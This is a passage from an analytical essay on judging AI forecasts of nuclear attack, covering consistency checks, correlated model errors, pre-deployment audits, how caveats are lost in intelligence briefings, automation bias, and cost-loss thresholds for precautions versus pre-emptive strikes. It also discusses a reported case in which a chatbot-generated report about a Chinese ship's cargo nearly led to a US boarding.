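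Paleka and colleagues ran ten such checks on language models from 2024 and compared the results with the models' Brier scores. The most informative check, on conditional forecasts, tested whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, equaled the chance of both. Models that did worse on this check tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The simple check on an event and its opposite was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. The researchers warn that they tested few models, and that better models may just be both more accurate and more consistent.

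The official can also check whether published forecasts are consistent with each other. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports expert forecasts of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030: 1.3% overall, 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region, and 1.1% if it doesn't. The overall figure should be an average of the other two, weighted by the chance of a deployment, so the three are consistent only if that chance is about 9%. Anyone who thinks a deployment is much more likely than that can't accept all three figures.

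People also fail such checks. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, 50 of the 151 participants gave at least one forecast that contradicted their others.

Failing a consistency check proves that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but passing proves much less. A system that answers 50% to every question will pass several of the checks. A system can also put its forecasts in the right order when all of them are wrong by the same factor. Forecasts of 3% for a nuclear attack, 5% for any detonation abroad and 8% for any deliberate detonation are in the right order, but so are 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.8%. When Paleka and colleagues forced a model to be more consistent, it did not reliably become more accurate, though a more recent method by Yuan and colleagues did improve accuracy.

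### Sealed forecasts and secret questions

Companies that sell forecasts can choose which ones to show. To prevent this, an agency could require a developer to submit every forecast to an outside body before the outcome is known, along with the exact question, the date and the model version. If the forecasts are secret, the developer can publish a hash, which is a short code computed from the forecast file. If anyone changed the file later, it would no longer match the published hash.

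Lodging forecasts in a sealed record before the outcome is known prevents anyone from writing them in hindsight or quietly deleting the wrong ones. This would have settled much of the doubt about claims to have predicted the invasion of Ukraine. But it doesn't add events to check the forecasts against, so even an honest record of 3% nuclear-strike forecasts for North Korea would be nearly worthless as evidence of accuracy after a year.

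Trials on classified questions could produce results faster. Intelligence archives contain answers that have never been published, such as whether North Korea moved missiles to a certain base in a certain week, so a model can't have memorised them or found them through a search engine. Agency staff who don't know the answers could give the system the question analysts faced and the reports available at the time. Graders could then score the system's forecasts and the analysts' forecasts without knowing which were which.

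The value of such a trial would depend largely on which cases are chosen. Archivists remember crises, so they may pick weeks when something happened. To measure false alarms, they also need many uneventful weeks, and frightening ones that came to nothing. By the rule of three, an agency would need about 300 quiet cases without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. North Korea's record alone doesn't contain enough independent months, but the records of several countries together might.

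A good result would show the agency that the system handles secret reports well and that its skill doesn't depend on having seen published answers. But the archives contain no North Korean nuclear attacks either. They may contain near misses, but these are useful only if someone can say how close each came to an attack, which is itself a judgement about what a leader would have done.

### Whether a second system is a second opinion

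The official could ask another company's system. If it also gives 3%, she may feel reassured, but how much she has learned depends on whether the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. For N equally good systems whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another:

equivalent number of independent systems = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the errors of different systems have a correlation of 0.5, ten systems provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would provide no more than two independent ones would. Disease forecasting has the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that a combination of models had an error 34% below a simple baseline, compared with 33% for the best single model. The models fell into a few families whose members made nearly identical errors.

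Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved questions to three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and he concluded that the models behave like a single oracle with some noise. That figure probably overstates how similar the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so any two models' errors on a question include the same outcome. If one program forecast 30% for every question and another forecast 40%, their errors would be perfectly correlated by this measure.

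More worryingly, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. If systems share a bias like this, comparing one system's forecast with another's won't reveal it. However, these were older models without search, and newer systems may not have the same bias.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared newer models on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and found that the strongest ones also made closely correlated predictions. The best way to use five forecasts per question was to divide them among four different models instead of asking the best model five times. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly concludes that a weaker forecaster with different errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats the others' forecasts.

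Forecasts can agree because they are accurate, so agreement isn't always a fault. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites evidence that the more accurate a model's forecasts are, the more closely they match those of human crowds. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected, since some questions are hard for all of them.

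Disagreement among forecasts does not guarantee that their errors are independent, either. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) distinguishes between estimates that are spread out and errors that are only weakly related. If the true risk of a North Korean attack is 0.3%, forecasts of 3% and 10% are far apart, but both are much too high, and their average is less accurate than the 3% forecast alone.

Nobody can measure how far the systems' errors coincide in forecasts of nuclear attacks, because there are no outcomes to compare the forecasts with. There is good reason to suspect that the errors do coincide, because the models were trained on much the same public writing about Kim's intentions, by a fairly small group of specialists. If those specialists are wrong about what would make him use a nuclear weapon, every model may have learned the same mistake.

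An agency can at least give each AI system different evidence. *LLM-based Agents* recommends reporting how much the agents' evidence overlaps, as well as how different their models are. One system could work only from satellite reports and another only from diplomatic traffic. If both gave a 3% estimate, their agreement would be stronger evidence for it than if they had read the same news story. If one gave 3% and the other 0.3%, staff could compare each stage of their reasoning to find where they differ.

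### Giving a range

Kwong and colleagues urge forecasters to round nuclear probabilities to one significant figure, or even to the nearest power of ten, and to state their uncertainty. They also suggest that decision-makers ask for the range of individual estimates behind any agreed figure. A decision-maker might then read "between 0.3% and 10%, depending on the forecaster" instead of "3%".

How useful the range is depends on where it comes from. Ten runs of one model show how much its answers vary by chance. If they all fall between 2% and 4%, the model is consistent, but the true risk could still be 0.1%. A range drawn from different models, human experts and different assumptions about the base rate would be wider and would better reflect the uncertainty. The true figure could still lie outside that range, because it only records disagreement among the forecasters consulted.

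Discussion can also narrow a range for bad reasons. Kwong and colleagues did not let participants reveal their numbers to one another, partly because people may move towards the group under social pressure without being persuaded. AI agents that read one another's answers before settling on a forecast could produce the same false agreement.

They also advise decision-makers to ask each adviser which path to nuclear use seems most likely. The question is equally useful for AI systems. Two systems could both give 3% by coincidence, with one forecast based on the chance of a war that threatens Kim's rule and the other on the chance that a North Korean commander mistakes an exercise for an invasion.

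### An audit before the number reaches a brief

An agency could turn these tests into an audit that a system must pass before its nuclear forecasts go to senior officials. Someone other than the developer should run the audit, and the agency should set the pass marks beforehand, because people easily excuse a failure once they have paid for the system. The logical checks would come first, since they take an afternoon. Scoring forecasts of other rare events would take a few months, and the classified trial perhaps longer. The developer would have to file all its forecasts throughout the audit.

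The auditor would also need to repeat the cheaper tests whenever the developer changes the model, the search tool or the final adjustment, because a system that passed before the change may give quite different answers after it. The auditor should look especially closely at adjustments that use an exponent to push probabilities away from 50%, since one such formula turns 3% into 0.24%.

This kind of audit is better for rejecting systems than for approving them. If events that a system gives a 3% probability happen only 0.3% of the time, an agency has good reason not to use the system's forecast of a nuclear attack. If they happen 3% of the time, the agency has merely found no reason to reject the system.

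The official should see the audit's results next to the forecast. A short note might read: "This system gave each of 400 unrelated political events about a 3% chance, and 14 of them happened. Its forecasts for North Korea are consistent with one another. Two other systems, using mostly the same news, gave 0.4% and 2%. Nobody has been able to test its forecasts of nuclear attack."

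## How officials receive a forecast and where they misread it

A forecast can lose most of its caveats before it reaches an official. Suppose an auditor passes on the 3% forecast for North Korea with the test results attached. An analyst writes up both in a report, an editor shortens the report for the morning brief, and a briefer has about a minute to cover it aloud. Each has good reasons to leave something out.

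### What drops out on the way

The wording might change like this (the example is invented):

| Stage | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| System's output and auditor's note | 3% chance that North Korea detonates a nuclear weapon in an attack on another state's territory or forces between 8 October and 6 November; other systems gave 0.4% and 2%; untested on nuclear attacks | Nothing |
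| Analyst's report | An AI forecasting system puts the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack in the next month at 3%, up from 0.3% | The range, the exact question and the lack of testing |
| Morning brief | The risk of a North Korean nuclear attack has risen tenfold | The probability, the time window and the AI system |
| Spoken briefing | A North Korean nuclear attack is now a serious possibility | The size of the change |
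| Official's remark to a colleague | The agencies think Kim may use nuclear weapons | Any sign that this began as a forecast |

The most damaging error may be losing track of the period a forecast covers. If the risk is 3% every month and an official later remembers 3% as the risk for the whole year, she underestimates the year's risk about tenfold.

If an official has seen an AI system's forecast of 3% and another agency repeats the figure without mentioning the system, she may take it as independent confirmation.

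The official is poorly placed to notice any of this. *AI and Expertise*, by a CIA counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name William Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating both observation and interpretation. An official reads a brief on North Korea because she can't study the country herself.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that the most important parts of an analyst's work, such as the rival explanations and the doubts about sources, are usually left out of the finished report. It proposes using AI to preserve the whole chain of reasoning and delivering that instead. Its writers build such programmes, so they have a stake in its adoption. An official with a minute to spare would not read the chain, but her staff could use it to find out where a figure such as 3% came from.

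### Turning numbers into words

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

American intelligence agencies now have a standard vocabulary. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the rules for their written analysis, ties each phrase to a range of probabilities:

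| Permitted phrases | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

This scale would have prevented the confusion over Yugoslavia, but it works badly for rare disasters. The official's 3% becomes "remote". Last month's 0.3% is below the bottom of the scale, and an analyst who had to choose a phrase would probably also have written "remote", which would hide the tenfold rise. A later rise to 6%, only a doubling, would change the phrase to "very unlikely", and an official could easily read that as good news.

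The scale also makes forecasts on ordinary questions somewhat less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took nearly 900,000 forecasts from the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won and rounded them to verbal categories of this kind. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. An analyst can avoid the problem by printing the number beside the phrase.

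The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence for a judgement. Analysts must not put the two in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A correct version for North Korea would be: "The chance of an attack in the next 30 days is remote (about 3%). We have low confidence in this judgement because nobody has been able to test the method on nuclear attacks." Low confidence here means that the true figure could be well below or well above 3%, but a hurried reader may think it means the danger is smaller than 3%.

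Other standards in the directive would restore much of what was lost in the invented example. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgements. But these rules apply to intelligence reports, not to a forecast that the official's assistant gets from a commercial system and forwards by email.

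Stebbins and colleagues want to fit forecasts into this framework. They think forecasters' habits of writing precise questions, reasoning in probabilities and measuring uncertainty support the principles already in the intelligence directives. Analysts would use forecasts alongside familiar methods such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which a group argues from the adversary's side. For example, if a red team concluded that Kim would disperse his missile launchers before an attack, the analyst could request a forecast of whether he will do so by a given date and report it next to the red team's reasoning.

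This proposal is practical because it makes an author responsible for defending the 3% estimate. The directive would still need finer divisions below 5% on its scale, or a rule that analysts always give the numerical probability of very rare events.

### Do numbers make officials reckless?

Some analysts have avoided stating probabilities as numbers for fear that a figure like "3%" would sound more scientific than it is and encourage officials to act on it. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear in survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who read them in words.

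That is good evidence for printing the number, though the decisions were hypothetical and no AI was involved. In the same experiments, however, using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, especially the least accurate participants. So the official may handle a 3% forecast sensibly and still do badly if she replaces it with her own figure.

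### A Chinese ship and a well-formatted report

Officials can also trust a claim because it arrives in the right format. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes such a case. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

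Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* relays CNN's account of an analyst at US Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the cargo was nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

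The military prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were planning to board it, and two others said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

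This account relies entirely on four people whom CNN did not name. Neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch, where the underlying intelligence originated, responded to CNN's questions. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Jerusalem Post credits the analyst with finding the mistake, but the other outlets credit officials who examined the report, which seems more likely because the analyst had already sent it out. "Almost started a war" is one person's opinion, and a boarding might have led only to an angry Chinese protest.

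The report was a claim about a present fact, the cargo, so officials who looked harder could find the error before anyone boarded. Officials can't check a 3% forecast of an attack next month in the same way, because no present fact would show whether it is right.

The second use of AI still makes the case relevant to forecasts. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that it put the finding into the format that military decision-makers are used to trusting. Commanders then treated the contents as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Trusting the format was reasonable when such a report took hours to produce and usually involved colleagues who would ask where the claim came from, because the format was then weak evidence that somebody had checked. AI can now produce a report in the same format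 within seconds, without anyone checking the claim.

A forecast can seem more authoritative than it is because it looks thoroughly researched. A probability with several paragraphs of reasons and a long list of sources looks like weeks of work, but the FutureSearch system that cited 212 sources on respiratory infections ran for five minutes. Three former intelligence officers make a similar complaint in The Cipher Brief's *If You Can Run a Spy, You Can Run AI*. They recommend managing AI as a case officer manages a human informant, which requires knowing how well the source has done on each specific kind of task.

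AI mainly makes it quicker and easier to turn a bad inference into an official document. As one of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." The ship case doesn't show that AI reports mislead commanders more often than human ones. American agencies made a far more consequential mistake about Iraq's weapons in 2002 without using chatbots.

There will probably be more such documents. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a plan to give AI models to its roughly three million military and civilian personnel. Officials told CNN that there is no single set of standards for checking the models' output, and one source said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that some officials feel AI is putting analysts under pressure to write faster.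 The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate and cite AI-assisted findings, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*.

### Trusting the system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own or other evidence. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from an AI system and some from a human analyst.

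People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. People who knew a little about it were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's stated competence also mattered, so an auditor's note about testing could change how much an official defers to a system.

Many senior officials probably now know a little about AI, which was the risky level of knowledge in this experiment. But the participants were members of the public, and they were identifying something already in the sky. CNN's sources, giving their impressions rather than measurements, suggested a different pattern, in which younger analysts are more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny.

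Deferring to AI is not always a mistake. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast with the help of a language model. Those with a capable model were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group whose weaker model offered no forecasts. The researchers told one version of the capable model to be overconfident and neglect base rates, but it helped about as much as the version they told to reason like a superforecaster. People may have ignored its worst advice, or benefited simply from having to discuss the question.

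An official who has watched an AI system forecast elections and ceasefires well for a year has good reason to trust its forecast of the next election. She may wrongly extend that trust to its forecast of a nuclear attack, for which it has no track record, and the two numbers in her brief won't show that difference.

### Ignoring the forecast

Leaders have also dismissed forecasts that turned out to be right. Charles Allen, the senior American intelligence officer responsible for warning, put the chance of an Iraqi military operation against Kuwait at better than 60% on 25 July 1990, eight days before Iraq invaded. Arab leaders were assuring Washington that Saddam Hussein was bluffing to get money and territory, and most senior officials agreed.

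In October 1990, an American intelligence estimate concluded that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and would probably break up within two. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the following June, and war began. The estimate had little effect on American policy.

Such stories are weaker evidence than they seem, because people remember the warnings that came true. Allen's forecast also left a chance of up to 40% that Iraq would not attack, and the leaders who disagreed with him had met Saddam. But anyone who took a 60% chance of war seriously would have spent that week preparing for it. The Yugoslav estimate also concluded that the United States and its allies could do little to keep the country together, so even an official who believed it had no obvious next step.

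One reason for this neglect is that officials trust their own judgement more than they should. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. An official who is 99.9% sure that Kim is bluffing will see no need to adjust her view for an AI system's 3% estimate, though she is probably less reliable than she thinks. A few minutes of training reduced the officials' overconfidence.

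People can also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it than on a human, even when they had seen it do better. This is especially unfair for rare events, because a 3% forecast looks wrong in almost every month even when the probability is exactly right. An official may stop reading such forecasts after a year in which nothing happens.

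An agency could find out which way its officials lean. Before showing an official a forecast, her staff would ask for her own estimate, then ask again afterwards and calculate how far she moved:

share of the gap closed = ln(final estimate ÷ first estimate) ÷ ln(system's forecast ÷ first estimate)

Suppose an official starts with an estimate of 0.5%, reads the system's forecast of 3% and revises her estimate to 1%. She has doubled her estimate, but full agreement would have multiplied it by six, so her share of the full adjustment is ln 2 ÷ ln 6, or about 39%. The logarithms make the measure depend on ratios, which suits small probabilities. A share near 100% on every question would suggest automation bias, and a share near zero would suggest that the agency is wasting its money on forecasts.

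How much an official should defer to the system depends on how accurate she and the system are. Her staff could estimate the right amount from questions that have since resolved, but they can't do this for nuclear attacks. They could still check whether she defers to the system more on North Korea than on elections, which would be hard to justify.

### When the information is accurate

Even an official who reads a forecast correctly may not respond sensibly to it. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that present AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war by magnifying ordinary weaknesses of human judgement, even while people remain formally in charge. Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on how people perceive risk, and Lin studies technology and security.

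One of these weaknesses is psychic numbing, in which concern fails to grow with the number of victims. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. In one, participants considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and a nuclear strike on a city that would end it sooner with no further American deaths. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% supported it, compared with 27.6% of a separate group told it would kill 2 million.

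The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the strike that would kill 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but total support for either strike rose to 40%. Most of that support was for the smaller strike, apparently because 100,000 deaths seemed moderate compared with 2 million.

This matters for forecasts because the seriousness of a risk depends on the harm as well as the probability. A 3% chance of 2 million deaths is twenty times as bad, in expected deaths, as a 3% chance of 100,000. If an official responds to both in nearly the same way, a more accurate probability won't correct her mistake. The second result suggests that the options printed beneath a forecast could influence her as much as the forecast does.

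Slovic and Lin also expect AI to deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them. They imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official takes the movement as a possible sign of preparation. Any mistake would lie in what she infers from the detection.

The evidence for numbing is stronger than the evidence about AI. The participants were ordinary Americans choosing whether to attack, not officials interpreting a warning. The experiments involved no AI, so they can't show that AI makes numbing worse. A well-designed system might even help by setting out long-term consequences, such as famine, that a frightened leader would overlook. Still, the argument establishes that accurate information is not enough, so better forecasts will not automatically produce better decisions.

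### What promises of human control leave out

In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. The agreement rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it still allows a president to order an attack after reading an AI forecast.

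The promise also covers nuclear operations, where the Pentagon is doing the least with AI. Scharre and Depp report that these are a lower priority for now, while the department concentrates on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Forecasts reach the president through intelligence analysis. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, describes the agreement as only a starting point that leaves several issues open, including AI in early warning and decision support.

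The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had earlier made a broader commitment, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. As written, that would include an analyst's handling of a forecast. But a human was in the loop at every stage of the Chinese ship case. An analyst asked the question, accepted the answer and sent the report, and commanders acted on it.

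The rules that apply inside the Pentagon are also unclear. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, there was no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command and control (Hirsh 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Secret guidance may exist.

Extending the promise to every piece of AI-assisted information would be impractical, because AI already helps translate intercepts and sort satellite images, and no president could avoid relying on it. A narrower rule could require a named analyst to sign each forecast of nuclear use before it went to the president. The exact question, the dates, the range across systems and any test results would have to stay attached to the number. The analyst would also need the time and authority to hold a forecast back, because a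 ten-second signature would add little more than the second chatbot added to the report on the ship.

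## How high a probability justifies which action

The official can't verify the 3% forecast, but she still has to decide what to do this month. Whether 3% is high enough depends on the action she is considering. It can be thirty times the probability needed to justify one action and a small fraction of the probability needed to justify another.

### A threshold for cheap measures

Weather forecasters have long had a simple rule for this kind of decision, which is to act when the expected loss from not acting exceeds the cost of acting. *Predictability and economic value* traces the rule to Ångström in 1922. Suppose a town can grit its roads for $4,000 and would lose $1 million if ice formed on untreated roads. At a 0.4% chance of ice, the expected loss equals the cost of gritting, so the town should grit whenever the chance is higher.

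Gritting is supposed to prevent the whole loss, but a measure against nuclear attack would prevent only part of it. If a measure costs C and cuts a loss L by a fraction r, it is worth taking when the probability p of the attack is high enough:

p > C ÷ (rL)

In an invented example, a measure costs $50 million for the month, a nuclear attack would do $1 trillion of harm, and the measure would reduce that harm by 5%, or $50 billion. The measure is worth taking if the probability of an attack that month is above $50 million ÷ $50 billion, or 0.1%. If one forecast puts the risk at 0.3% and another at 3%, the measure would prevent $150 million of harm on average under the first and $1.5 billion under the second. Both amounts exceed its cost, so the official should take the measure whichever forecast is right. If the true risk were only 0.03%, the measure would prevent $15 million of harm on average,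 and she would waste the other $35 million.

The probability and the cost have to cover the same period. A risk of 0.03% a month adds up to about 3.5% over ten years, so a $50 million measure would easily be worth buying if it lasted ten years, but not if it cost $50 million every month.

According to CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, a forecast is most useful to someone whose cost-loss ratio (C ÷ L) equals the base rate. Someone with a much lower ratio will take precautions every day anyway, and someone with a much higher one will hardly ever take them. If the usual monthly risk from North Korea is 0.3%, the $50 million measure is worth taking every month, and no forecast is needed to time it.

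The forecast probability matters much more for a measure that costs $5 billion and would cut the harm by 20%. Its threshold is 2.5%, so a forecast of 3% justifies it but one of 0.3% doesn't.

### When the action could cause the attack

Pre-emption means attacking first because an enemy attack is believed to be imminent. The official can't treat it as a very expensive version of the $50 million measure, because a first strike could bring about the nuclear attack it is meant to prevent. Let q be the chance that the strike itself leads North Korea to use a nuclear weapon, and s the share of the original threat that the strike removes:

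risk after striking = q + (1 − q)(1 − s)p

Suppose the strike itself has a 20% chance of leading to nuclear use (q) and, very optimistically, removes the whole original threat (s = 100%). The risk after striking is then 20%, so striking can lower the risk only if the probability of nuclear use without a strike (p) is above 20%. If p is 3%, striking would make nuclear use nearly seven times as likely. If the strike removed only half the original threat, p would have to exceed 33%.

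These figures leave out the conventional war that a strike would probably start. If that war were certain and did a tenth as much harm as a nuclear attack, the threshold would rise from 20% to 30%. A supporter of pre-emption could reply that a strike would destroy many of North Korea's weapons, so any nuclear attack that followed would be smaller. If that attack did half as much harm, the threshold would fall back to 20%. Reasonable adjustments of this kind would leave the threshold far above 3%.

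Suppose the system forecasts 30% when the true risk is 3%. A strike would then raise the risk from 3% to 20%, although on the simple 20% test it appears to cut the risk by a third. With a loss of $1 trillion, the extra 17 percentage points amount to $170 billion of expected harm, or 3,400 times the cost of taking the $50 million measure needlessly.

### Why drastic actions need better forecasts

Before acting, the official can ask how wrong the forecast would have to be to reverse her decision.

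| Action | Threshold | Forecast | Decision | Error that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million measure | 0.1% | 3% | Act | Forecast more than 30 times too high |
| $5 billion measure | 2.5% | 3% | Act | Forecast more than 1.2 times too high |
| Pre-emptive strike | 20% | 3% | Don't strike | Forecast more than about 7 times too low |
| Pre-emptive strike | 20% | 30% | Strike | Forecast more than 1.5 times too high |

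Because a probability can't exceed 100%, a forecast can be at most five times a threshold of 20%, but up to a thousand times a threshold of 0.1%. Minor precautions, unlike a first strike, have low thresholds, so they can be justified even when the forecast is many times too high.

High forecasts of rare events are also especially likely to be mistakes. Suppose the true risk is 3% in 1,000 tense months and 30% in five others. The system is right in all but 20 of these months, when it forecasts 30% instead of 3%. It therefore makes 25 forecasts of 30%, but the average true risk in those months is only 8.4%. A government that struck after every 30% forecast would more than double the risk of nuclear use, even though the system was accurate in 98% of the months.

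The official would therefore need much stronger proof of accuracy for a strike than for the $50 million measure, and she can't get that proof for nuclear forecasts. If she thinks the true risk is either 30% or 3%, she would have to be at least 63% sure it is 30% before the average of the two, weighted by her confidence in each, passed 20%.

### The value of waiting

Holding off on a strike has a value that the simple comparison of risks leaves out, because a government that waits can still strike the next day but can't undo a strike it has already made.

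Suppose the official thinks the 30-day risk is equally likely to be 47% or 3%. The average is 25%, which is above the 20% threshold. But she expects intelligence within three days that will show which figure is right. If she waits, she will strike only if the risk is 47%. In that case, there is about a 6% chance that North Korea attacks during the three days. The total chance of nuclear use is therefore about 14% if she waits, compared with 20% if she strikes now.

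Waiting for more intelligence is worth less if it is unlikely to settle the question, or if North Korea is about to hide its missiles where a strike can't reach them. Officials must judge whether either condition holds, and they may be wrong. An official who fears losing the chance to strike may overestimate how quickly it is disappearing.

She has little reason to delay the $50 million measure, because she can start it today and stop it next week if the new intelligence is reassuring.

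### Where the rule breaks down

The $1 trillion loss is invented, and any real figure would be contestable. It counts only deaths, 100,000 of them at $10 million each. At the same rate, an attack that killed 2 million people would do $20 trillion of harm, which would lower the threshold for the $50 million measure to 0.005%. There is no accepted dollar value for the end of an alliance, or for other countries deciding that they need nuclear weapons too. The total also depends on whose losses count. Most of the victims of a war in Korea would be Koreans, so an official in Washington who counted only American losses would reach a different total from her counterpart in Seoul.

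She can avoid some of this by solving the formula for the loss instead. At a risk of 0.3%, the $50 million measure is worth taking if the loss exceeds about $333 billion. Deciding whether a nuclear attack would be worse than that is much easier than putting a dollar value on one. For pre-emption, the dollar value mostly cancels out because both sides of the comparison include a nuclear attack.

Her probabilities are uncertain too. For a single decision with fixed costs and losses, the usual approach is to average them, so even a small chance of a high risk can raise the result a lot. If she is 90% sure that the risk is 0.03% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 3%, her average is about 0.33%. That is high enough to justify the $50 million measure, even though she thinks the actual risk is probably too low to justify it.

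Some people distrust such averages and would choose the option with the least bad worst case. That rule also favours the cheap measure, since the worst case is then an attack that does slightly less harm than it would without the measure. The rule does not clearly favour or oppose pre-emption, because the worst case is a nuclear attack with or without a first strike.

Repeated warnings can weaken a measure that depends on people's cooperation. Roulston and Smith (2004) changed the weather model so that users became less likely to follow warnings as false alarms increased. They found that forecasters could then do better by warning only when the probability was above the cost-loss ratio. In the North Korean case, if alarm fatigue halved the measure's effect, its threshold would double to 0.2%. A forecast of 0.3% would still narrowly exceed that threshold.

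The formula is least trustworthy when it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If a nuclear attack could set off a global war that did $1,000 trillion of harm, the threshold for the $50 million measure would fall to one in a million. Anyone could justify almost any expense by imagining a large enough catastrophe. No forecaster can reliably tell one in a million from one in a hundred million. Even the eight skilled forecasters who estimated the chance of a nuclear detonation over London differed by more than a factor of 100.

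At such low probabilities, small side effects can also outweigh the benefit. Even at a risk of 0.3%, the $50 million measure has a net expected benefit of only $100 million, which is 0.01% of the $1 trillion loss. If the measure alarmed North Korea enough to raise the risk from 0.3% to 0.32%, it would do more harm than good.

Ignoring every risk below a fixed probability would be simple but dangerous, because a large risk can be divided into many small ones that each fall below the threshold. A better approach is to make speculative measures compete for funding with measures against better-understood dangers. Officials would then have to explain why $50 million should go to a one-in-a-million risk rather than to one with a known death rate.

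### What the action would change

An official choosing a policy needs to know what difference it would make. The 20% in the pre-emption example has to be the risk that a strike would cause. Blinken's worry about a rise from 5% to 15% was relevant to his decision only if sending the weapons would cause the increase.

An ordinary conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of the action being considered. Astral Codex Ten describes an adviser asking whether the Democrats should nominate Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for president. An AI system might forecast a 90% chance that Ocasio-Cortez wins if nominated and a 50% chance for Newsom. But the forecast might reflect an assumption that the party would nominate a socialist mainly during an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republican government anyway. Newsom could therefore still be the stronger candidate.

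Some invented numbers show how this could happen:

| | Newsom's chance if nominated | Ocasio-Cortez's chance if nominated |
|---|---|---|
| Economic crisis | 96% | 94% |
| No crisis | 45% | 35% |

Newsom is the better choice in both rows. But suppose a crisis occurs in 93% of the possible futures in which the party nominates Ocasio-Cortez and in 10% of those in which it nominates Newsom. The conditional forecasts are then about 90% for her and 50% for him. To compare the candidates fairly, the adviser has to assume the same chance of a crisis for both. With a 30% chance of a crisis, the forecasts would be 60% for Newsom and 53% for Ocasio-Cortez.

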